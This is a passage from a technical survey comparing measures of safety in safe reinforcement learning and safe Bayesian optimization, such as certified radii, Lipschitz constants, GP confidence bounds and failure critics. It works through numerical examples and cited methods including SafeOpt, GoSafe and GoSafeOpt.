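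The result depends on how long each action lasts. If the driver can choose again after a tenth of a second, every action in P is safe for that short time, so P and R have the same value. The size of the set also depends on the units of the actions.

The measure can also serve as a buffer. Heim and colleagues define a safe level as the set of states whose measure is above a chosen number λ. Without disturbances, every state in this set has at least one action that keeps the measure above λ.

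A learner can estimate the measure without a model of the dynamics:

1. A GP predicts, for each state and action, how much choice the next state will offer.
2. The learner considers the actions that are likely enough to lead to a state with sufficient choice, and takes the one with the most uncertain prediction. If there are none, it takes the action most likely to be safe.
3. If the system fails, the learner records a 0. Otherwise it records the current estimate for the state it has reached.

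The estimate in step 3 has to be optimistic, because the learner might otherwise give a viable action a value of 0. Step 2 uses a more cautious estimate to avoid failures. Heim and colleagues found in simulations that this greatly reduced failures during learning, but they cannot guarantee safety until the estimate converges. They recommend the method for systems that are hard to model and whose failures are costly but not critical.

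### Predicting failure

A *failure critic* is a model, often a neural network, that predicts how likely the system is to fail. After each step, the learner moves the prediction towards 1 if the system has failed, and otherwise towards γ times the prediction for the next step, where γ is slightly below 1.

The discount γ can make an inevitable crash look unlikely. Even with full braking, the car in Q hits the obstacle after 2 seconds, or 20 steps if the controller acts ten times a second. The critic's value should then be γ²⁰, which is 0.82 for γ = 0.99 but 0.12 for γ = 0.9.

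A critic also usually estimates a state's risk under the current policy instead of the best one. State P is safe if the policy brakes at once, but its failure probability is 1 if the policy always waits more than a second. The estimate helps decide whether to trust the current policy, but it does not show whether a backup controller could still save the car. A critic needs examples of failure, which the learner may have to get from a simulator or old records.

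### Which of these numbers are distances?

The table compares the measures on the three states. For the choice of actions, the driver holds each acceleration for one second. For the critic, the policy brakes fully and γ is 0.99.

| Measure | P | Q | R | Order, riskiest first | What the size means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | 20 m | 30 m | 10 m | R, P, Q | distance to the obstacle now |
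| Hamilton–Jacobi value | 10 m | −10 m | 9.6 m | Q, R, P | smallest future clearance under the best control |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 1.5 s | 5 s | Q, P, R | time left at constant speed |
| Safety index (n = 0.5) | −1.3 | 0.8 | −2.5 | Q, P, R | nothing by itself; a positive sign means danger |
| Share of viable actions | 50% | 0% | 100% | Q, P, R | how much choice remains |
| Failure critic | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | Q, then P and R equal | discounted probability of failure |

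Only the signed distance measures how far the present state is from failure, and it depends on position alone. The Hamilton–Jacobi value, V, is a distance that will occur in the future. If the designer defines failure with another function, such as a temperature limit, V has that function's units.

Only the sign of a barrier function has a fixed meaning. Cubing the stopping margin would change P's value from 10 to 1,000 and R's from 9.6 to 885, but the set of safe states would stay the same. An engineer who sees a barrier value of 1,000 therefore can't tell how far the system is from danger without knowing how the function was constructed.

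A Lipschitz constant can turn such a value into a distance between states, just as it gives a certified radius for parameters. Suppose the distance between two states is their difference in position, in metres, plus their difference in speed, in metres per second. The stopping margin then changes by at most 4 per unit of distance for speeds up to 20 metres per second, because braking distance rises steeply with speed. P has a margin of 10, so no doomed state in that speed range is within 2.5 units of P. The nearest one is about 4.1 units away.

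### Checking stability on a grid

Lipschitz constants also help when a computer can check only a finite number of states. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) count a state as safe if the current policy eventually brings the system from there back to a goal state. These states make up the *region of attraction*.

They certify part of this region with a *Lyapunov function* W, which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. Energy is often a suitable choice for a mechanical system. If every step from a state with 0 < W(x) ≤ c lowers W, a system that starts in the set where W(x) ≤ c stays there and converges to the goal. The difference c − W(x) is positive inside the set and negative outside it, although W(x) is not a distance to danger.

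To cover the states between grid points, Berkenkamp and colleagues require a larger decrease at the points themselves:

upper bound on W(next state) < W(x) − L · τ.

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how fast the change in W can vary between states. The upper bound comes from a GP model of the dynamics. If the decrease at a grid point is more than L · τ, that point's certified radius is longer than τ, so W also decreases at every state for which this is the nearest grid point.

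For example, suppose a one-dimensional system has state x between −1 and 1, the next state is x + u, the policy is u = −0.5x, and W is x². Each step halves x and lowers W by 0.75x². The formula that Berkenkamp and colleagues use gives L = 5. With τ = 0.01, the decrease must be more than Lτ = 0.05, so every grid point within about 0.26 of the goal fails the test, even though the system is stable there. Reducing that distance tenfold requires a grid 100 times finer.

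An initial policy known to be stable near the goal can cover the gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used local Lipschitz constants in their experiments, which greatly sped up exploration. The number of grid points still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

The learner only tries actions that will keep the system in the certified region, then uses the results to improve the model, which lets it update the policy and certify a larger region. The test used a simulated pendulum whose motor could not hold it up beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably, the policy (a neural network) performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. The confidence bounds used β = 2, so the statistical guarantee in this test applied only to each state separately.

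### Safe states need a way back

A rover may be able to stand safely at the bottom of a crater but be unable to climb out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, therefore impose three conditions before a state joins the certified set:

1. The new state, s, must pass SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule, applied to states instead of parameters.
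2. The learner must be able to reach s in one step from the certified set.
3. It must be able to return to the certified set through states that meet the first condition.

The CoLSafe-MDP algorithm is given where each action leads but must estimate which states are safe, using the same weighted average that CoLSafe uses for controller settings. Because the number of states is finite, the algorithm can store running totals for each one, so the time needed to add a measurement doesn't grow with the amount of data.

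The researchers tested the algorithm on a map of Mars divided into 40 by 40 cells, where slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe. The safety value was minus the tangent of the slope, so the threshold was −0.55. They assumed L = 0.08 per cell. If the learner knew for certain that one cell was flat, it could certify cells up to 6.9 cell widths away, provided it could also reach them and return. The weighted average's bandwidth of one cell reduces this distance to less than 5.9 cell widths.

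| Result on the Mars map | CoLSafe-MDP | GP-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Reported number of certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Violations during exploration | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The speed advantage is clear, but the 1,979 certified states cannot all be different safe cells, because a 40 by 40 map has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them were unsafe. The GP-based method also stopped exploring early once the best policy stayed inside the certified set, which would lower its count anyway. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their own method needs more iterations to expand the certified set. On randomly generated 20 by 20 maps, neither method caused a violation, and both found similar rewards.

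### Trying an uncertified controller with a backup ready

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap between two safe regions of parameters because it checks whether a setting is safe only before the trial, then lets the trial run to the end. On a robot, the learner can also monitor the state during the trial and intervene. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this to try settings that the learner has not certified as safe.

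GoSafe certifies pairs, each made up of a controller setting and a starting state. Its safety function g(θ, x) is the lowest safety value during a trial with setting θ that starts in state x. One Lipschitz constant limits how fast g changes with the setting and another how fast it changes with the state. The algorithm has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It tries other starting states and settings to find out from which states a known controller can keep the system safe.
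3. It tries an uncertified setting. If the state reaches the edge of the certified states, GoSafe switches to a setting that it has certified for that state.

If a trial in stage 3 ends without a switch, GoSafe has found a new safe setting, possibly separated by unsafe settings from those it already knew were safe. It can then explore the surrounding region with SafeOpt. If GoSafe switches, the setting might still have been safe, so GoSafe reconsiders it after certifying more states. With the right constants, all trials are safe with high probability. GoSafe can also find the best setting overall, provided that the trial with that setting never reaches the edge of the states GoSafe can certify.

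Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two gains on a real Furuta pendulum. GoSafe spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. It stopped most trials in the third stage early, but eventually found a second safe region, where the best controller was slightly better than the best one in the first region. The pendulum never fell. An optimizer that allows failures found a similar controller in far fewer trials, 28 in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second.

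The second stage becomes impractical when there are more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a simpler source of backups. If a trial with setting θₛ was safe from start to finish, then θₛ is a safe backup for every state xₛ the system passed through, because the rest of the trial was safe from there. The learner stores each pair (θₛ, xₛ) and doesn't need to explore the states separately.

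During a risky trial, GoSafeOpt compares the current state x with the stored ones. It lets the trial continue only if at least one stored pair satisfies

l(θₛ) ≥ L · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ),

where the threshold is 0 and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements. Each stored state therefore has a certified radius of l(θₛ)/L − Ξ. If l is 2, L is 4 and Ξ is 0.1, the trial can continue while the state is within 0.4 of that stored state. Unlike the fixed cut-off for distance from stored cases, this radius shrinks when the stored trial had little safety margin.

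The method works only if the safety value of a trial is the lowest value reached at any moment, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. It would not work for a limit on the total heat a motor produces during a trial, because the backup controller can't remove heat the motor has already produced.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with six state variables. In one task with two controller parameters, SafeOpt barely improved on the initial controller, while GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best value found by a grid search. Over 20 runs of 200 trials each, an average of 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. The failures occurred in the part of GoSafeOpt that works like SafeOpt, after it had moved into the new region, and not while it was trying uncertified settings.

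In a second task, the arm had to follow a path near a wall, and the learner tuned four parameters. GoSafeOpt again found better controllers than a version of SafeOpt designed for more parameters, and neither had an unsafe trial in 20 runs. An optimizer that allows failures performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

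## Which parameters change from clear to risky when the measure changes?

In the running example, whether setting A (θ = 3) or setting B (θ = 7) looks riskier depends on the measure. The last two rows of the table assume, as before, that the learner has run several trials near A and none near B, and that its estimates equal the true values.

| Measure | A | B | Riskier setting |
|---|---|---|---|
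| Margin | 1 | 3 | A |
| True distance | 2 | 1 | B |
| Global certified radius (L = 3) | 0.33 | 1 | A |
| Local certified radius | 2 | 1 | B |
| Probability of violation | about 3 in 10 million | about 3 in 100 | B |
| Lower confidence bound (β = 2) | 0.6 | −0.2 | B |

Four of the six rows rank B as riskier, but that count means little. The global radius is the margin in different units, and the local radius matches the true distance here only because the engineer knows the slopes exactly. The statistical rows would rank A as riskier if the learner had run its trials near B instead. With the two standard deviations swapped, A would have a 27 per cent probability of violation and a lower bound of −2.2. Both rows would also rank A as riskier if the standard deviations were equal, because they would then follow the margin.

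The two statistical measures can also disagree with each other. Suppose a few trials near B cut its standard deviation from 1.6 to 1. Its lower bound rises to 1, above A's 0.6, but its probability of violation is still 0.13 per cent, thousands of times higher than A's. They disagree because the lower bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimate, while the probability depends on the ratio of the two.

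### The stretches that change

The next table applies each measure to the whole safe range, [1, 8]. False alarms and misses are relative to true distance. In the last two rows, the standard deviation is the same everywhere and the estimates are exact.

| Rule for flagging a setting | Flagged | Total length | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance below 0.5 | [1, 1.5) and (7.5, 8] | 1.0 | none | none |
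| Local radius below 0.5 | [1, 1.5) and (7.5, 8] | 1.0 | none | none |
| Global radius below 0.5 (L = 3) | [1, 4) and (7.5, 8] | 3.5 | [1.5, 4) | none |
| Margin below 0.5 | [1, 2) and (7.83, 8] | 1.17 | [1.5, 2) | (7.5, 7.83] |
| Lower bound below 0 (standard deviation 0.5) | [1, 3) and (7.67, 8] | 2.33 | [1.5, 3) | (7.5, 7.67] |
| Lower bound below 0 (standard deviation 0.1) | [1, 1.4) and (7.93, 8] | 0.47 | none | [1.4, 1.5) and (7.5, 7.93] |

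The settings between 1.5 and 4 change from clear to risky under the global radius because the rule applies L = 3, which describes the steep side, to the gentle side. At 3.9 the margin is 1.45. A function falling at a rate of 3 would lose that margin in 0.48 units, but this one falls at a rate of 0.5 and takes 2.9 units.

The margin rule misclassifies parameters on both sides because its cut-off is measured in safety value, and 0.5 of safety value corresponds to 1 unit of θ on the gentle side but only 0.17 on the steep side. No single cut-off would fix both sides. A cut-off of c, for c up to 3, flags [1, 1 + 2c) and (8 − c/3, 8], so matching true distance requires c = 0.25 on the gentle side and c = 1.5 on the steep side.

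The lower bound flags fewer settings as the data improve, and with perfect data it would flag no safe setting at all.

### Order and inclusion

Two of these patterns hold for any safety function. With exact values of g(θ), dividing every margin by the same L does not change the parameters' order. Changing L only moves the cut-off, since the radius is below r exactly when the margin is below L · r. When the learner uses the lower bound l(θ) in place of g(θ), the radii follow the order of the lower bounds instead.

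With a valid L, the certified radius never exceeds the true distance, so the radius rule flags every setting that true distance flags. It also flags settings that lie at least r from the unsafe set but have a margin below L · r.

Local radii fall in between. Let Lₛ be the smallest valid constant within a distance s of θ, so that Lₛ ≤ L. Choosing s equal to the global radius gives

min(s, margin/Lₛ) = s,

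because margin/Lₛ is at least margin/L. The best choice of s can only do better, so

global radius ≤ best local radius ≤ true distance.

This ordering fails if the engineer uses only the slope at θ. *IF-CPS* (2026), which traces a controller's safety violations back to its training examples, defines the distance from a state to the constraint boundary as the margin divided by the slope at that state. The formula is exact when the safety function is a straight line. In the running example, it gives the correct distance of 2 for A, but 5.9 for θ = 6.9, which is only 1.1 from the unsafe set. The 0.5 rule would still flag the right settings because the slope is constant near each edge, but a cut-off of 1.2 would miss the settings between 6.8 and 7.

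### Changing the units

Suppose θ is a time and the engineer converts it from seconds to milliseconds. Distances and certified radii become 1,000 times larger, and L becomes 1,000 times smaller. With one parameter, the same values stay clear as long as the engineer also converts the cut-off from 0.5 to 500. With several parameters, converting one of them can change which limit is nearest, as it did for the gain and the time constant.

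The probability of violation has no units, but it depends on the kernel's length-scale, which has the same units as the parameter. If the engineer converts both together, every correlation and probability stays the same. Forgetting to convert the length-scale can change the probabilities a great deal. In the earlier example of a GP with a single trial, the nearer untried setting had a correlation of 0.9 with the tried one. Suppose the engineer switches to a unit half as large, which doubles all the parameter values, but leaves the length-scale at its old value. With a bell-shaped kernel, the correlation drops to 0.9⁴, or 0.66. The probability of violation rises from about 0.003 per cent to 4 per cent, and the lower bound falls from 0.89 to −0.22, so the learner is no longer allowed to try the setting.

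Refitting the model after the conversion is safe only if the fitting procedure doesn't depend on the old numbers. A fit that only maximises the likelihood of the data would find the converted length-scale, but one that also uses a default range or a prior for the length-scale might not.

Converting the safety function to different units multiplies the margin and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. The probability stays the same too if the engineer also rescales the GP's prior standard deviation and the noise.

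### Rescaling the safety function

Designers can also change the shape of the safety function without changing which settings are safe. For example, if they replace g with its cube and keep the threshold at 0, the safe set is still [1, 8]. A is still at distance 2 from the unsafe set, and B is still at distance 1.

The slope of g³ is 3g² times the slope of g. Just above θ = 7, it reaches its largest magnitude on the safe set, 3 × 9 × 3 = 81. It reaches 324 over the full range, but the safe-set constant is enough here because a path out of that set meets the threshold before leaving. The certified radius of A falls from 0.33 to 1/81, or 0.012, and that of B falls from 1 to 27/81, or 0.33. Their order stays the same because cubing preserves the order of values. No radius now exceeds 0.33, so the 0.5 rule flags the whole safe range, and even 4.5, the setting with the most room around it, changes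 from clear to risky.

Compressing large values doesn't help either. Eriksson and Poloczek (2020), in *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, transform each constraint measurement y into

sign(y) · ln(1 + |y|)

before fitting a GP. This magnifies the range around 0, where a change of sign separates acceptable settings from the others, and dampens large values. It was designed for problems in which the optimizer may try unacceptable settings along the way. In the running example, it gives A a value of 0.69 and B a value of 1.39, while the steepest slope is still 3. The radii are 0.23 and 0.46, and the 0.5 rule again flags everything.

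No smooth rescaling can lengthen any radius in this example. Let ψ be a smooth increasing function with ψ(0) = 0, and let m be its greatest slope between 0 and 3. On the steep side, g falls from 3 to 0 at a constant rate of 3, so the rescaled function ψ(g) needs a Lipschitz constant of 3m. Its value at θ is at most m · g(θ), so the radius is at most g(θ)/3, which is the radius the original function gives.

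Rescaling can help when the steepness depends only on the safety value. For the car braking on a dry road, using clearance as the safety function gave a radius of 3.2 metres per second at a speed of 6. If the safety function is instead 10 minus the speed, which is positive for the same speeds, L is 1 and the radius is 4, the true distance. But the engineer has to know how clearance depends on speed to choose that function.

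| Measure | θ in units 1,000 times smaller | g in units 1,000 times smaller | g replaced by g³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | same | 1,000 times larger | A stays at 1, B rises from 3 to 27 |
| True distance | 1,000 times larger | same | same |
| Certified radius | 1,000 times larger | same | A falls from 0.33 to 0.012, B from 1 to 0.33 |
| Probability of violation, same model | same | same | same |
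| Lower bound, same model | same | 1,000 times larger | A falls from 0.6 to 0.22, B moves from −0.2 to −0.008 |

The probability stays the same under cubing because g(θ) and its cube are negative in the same cases. It can change if the engineer fits a new GP to the cubed measurements. In the single-trial example, the measurement of 2 becomes 8. With the same kernel, noise variance and β, the lower bound at the farther setting rises from −0.74 to 2.2, so the learner is allowed to try a setting that was previously ruled out. With the logarithmic version, the measurement is 1.1 and the lower bound is −1.2. The trial and the threshold are the same in all three cases. A careful engineer would also adjust the noise variance and β for the cubed function, but there is no general rule for how to change a GP when its safety function changes shape.

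*Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) explicitly chooses to model the logarithm of a program's running time when keeping that time below a limit, because a time cannot be negative and a GP fits it poorly. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds and the best estimate for a setting is 5. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.35, the probability of exceeding the limit is 2.4 per cent. If the time itself is modelled with a normal distribution and the comparable standard deviation of 1.75 seconds, the probability is 0.2 per cent. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the setting would count as risky under the first model but clear under the second.

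### What each error costs

A false alarm reduces performance, and if the rule decides which trials are allowed, it may prevent exploration from starting. With L = 3 and the 0.5 rule, the learner could not run a trial at A. Yang and colleagues call an overly small feasible zone "practically meaningless", because a policy confined to it cannot accomplish any task.

If the rule is used to choose which setting to keep, a false alarm can exclude a better setting. Suppose the reward is highest at θ = 2 and falls by 1 for every unit away from it. That setting is 1 unit from the unsafe set, so it is clear when measured by true distance. With L = 3, the lowest setting allowed is 4, where the reward is 2 lower.

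Optimizers that multiply reward by safety can have the same problem even without a cut-off. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) describes a method that scores each candidate by its expected improvement times the probability of meeting each constraint. If the estimates put a candidate exactly on the limits of five constraints, its score falls to 1/32 of its expected improvement. The best design may well lie there. The paper mentions a modified score that makes such candidates more likely to be chosen.

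A miss can lead to a violation, whose severity depends on how far the value falls. Going 0.1 beyond the safe range gives a value of −0.3 on the steep side of the running example and −0.05 on the gentle side. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot models that act on images and instructions, points out that a plain count of violations does not show this difference. With a contact-force limit of 200 newtons, peaks of 201 and 500 newtons each count as one violation. The benchmark therefore also reports a severity index, the share of unsafe runs multiplied by their average severity. A robot that is unsafe in 4 per cent of runs with an average severity of 0.1 scores 0.004, which is better than the 0.008 scored by one that is unsafe in 1 per cent of runs with an average severity of 0.8. The index covers only the worst violation in each run, so it does not measure accumulated harm.

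The running example allows an exact trade-off between the two errors. For a margin cut-off c between 0.25 and 1.5, false alarms cover 2c − 0.5 units and misses cover 0.5 − c/3. If a unit of misses costs k times as much as a unit of false alarms, the total cost is

2c − 0.5 + k(0.5 − c/3).

This rises with c if k is below 6, which makes 0.25 the best cut-off, and falls if k is above 6, which makes 1.5 the best. The threshold of 6 is the ratio of the steep slope to the gentle one. Under the 0.5 rule, L = 3 also gives a cut-off of 1.5. A valid global constant is therefore the right choice here only when misses are very serious.

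Some methods let the engineer set the balance directly. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) compares its own algorithm with *violation avoidance*, which rejects a candidate if the nearest setting tried so far was unsafe. The rule weights the distances to safe and unsafe trials separately. With a safe trial at 7, a failure at 9 and equal weights, it would accept candidates up to 8, the true edge. Doubling the weight on the distance to safe trials lowers the limit to 7.67, while doubling the weight on the distance to unsafe trials raises it to 8.33, past the edge. The paper set both weights to 1. The rule cannot reject anything until at least one trial has failed.

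### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out which measure works best, an experimenter would have to change only the measure. The simplest way is to begin with fixed data. The experimenter uses each measure to label the same candidate settings clear or risky, with the same known functions, trials and fitted model, and then counts the wrong labels.

Because the measures have different units, the experimenter also has to match their cut-offs, for example by choosing each one so that all measures miss the same share of risky settings on a separate set of functions. It follows from the order result that, with matched cut-offs and exact values, the margin and the global certified radius would flag exactly the same settings. Matching also removes the advantage of L, which is that it supplies a cut-off before anyone has seen a failure. A separate test should therefore compare the cut-offs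 that engineers would choose in advance.

Once the measure controls the learner, it determines which trials the learner may run, so the data cannot stay fixed. The experimenter can still fix the starting settings, the noise, the GP, the rule for choosing among permitted trials, the list of candidates and the number of trials. The allowed violation rate must also be the same. For this reason, Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt with a hand-picked β cannot be compared meaningfully with their own versions. If the user finds β by trial and error, those trials are part of the method, and if the user guesses it, the method no longer aims for hard safety.

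Verifying a low violation rate takes many runs. If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the measure. LoSBO replaced SafeOpt's certification rule, but the main comparison also used a different β for choosing trials. The ISE tests used the same certification rule for every method and varied the rule for choosing trials. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) shows that certification and trial selection can be separated on a practical problem. Its algorithm, MCLoSBO, uses confidence bounds only to choose trials, so an experimenter could swap the certification rule without changing anything else.

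The closest test is in an appendix to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. The algorithm estimates an RKHS norm for the full range and for small cubes around each trial, then runs the most uncertain candidate from any of them. It uses cubes because unsafe regions are often the steepest, as with a controller's cost near the stability limit, and a norm for the full range has to allow for slopes in places the learner will never go.

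On one synthetic function, the algorithm explored better with the cubes than without them, and adding more and smaller cubes helped slightly. This agrees with the difference between global and local radii in the running example. But the evidence is only a set of plots for that function, and the cubes may also have changed the spacing of the candidates, because the algorithm divides each cube into its own grid. Eight points per parameter leave gaps of 0.14 across a range of 1, but only 0.007 across a cube 0.05 wide. In the same paper's tests with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt barely explored even when its assumed norm was small. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid.

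Stenger and colleagues note that controller tuning lacks standard benchmark problems, and they have started a small suite called TuneControl. Shared problems would make it easier to change the measure while keeping everything else the same.
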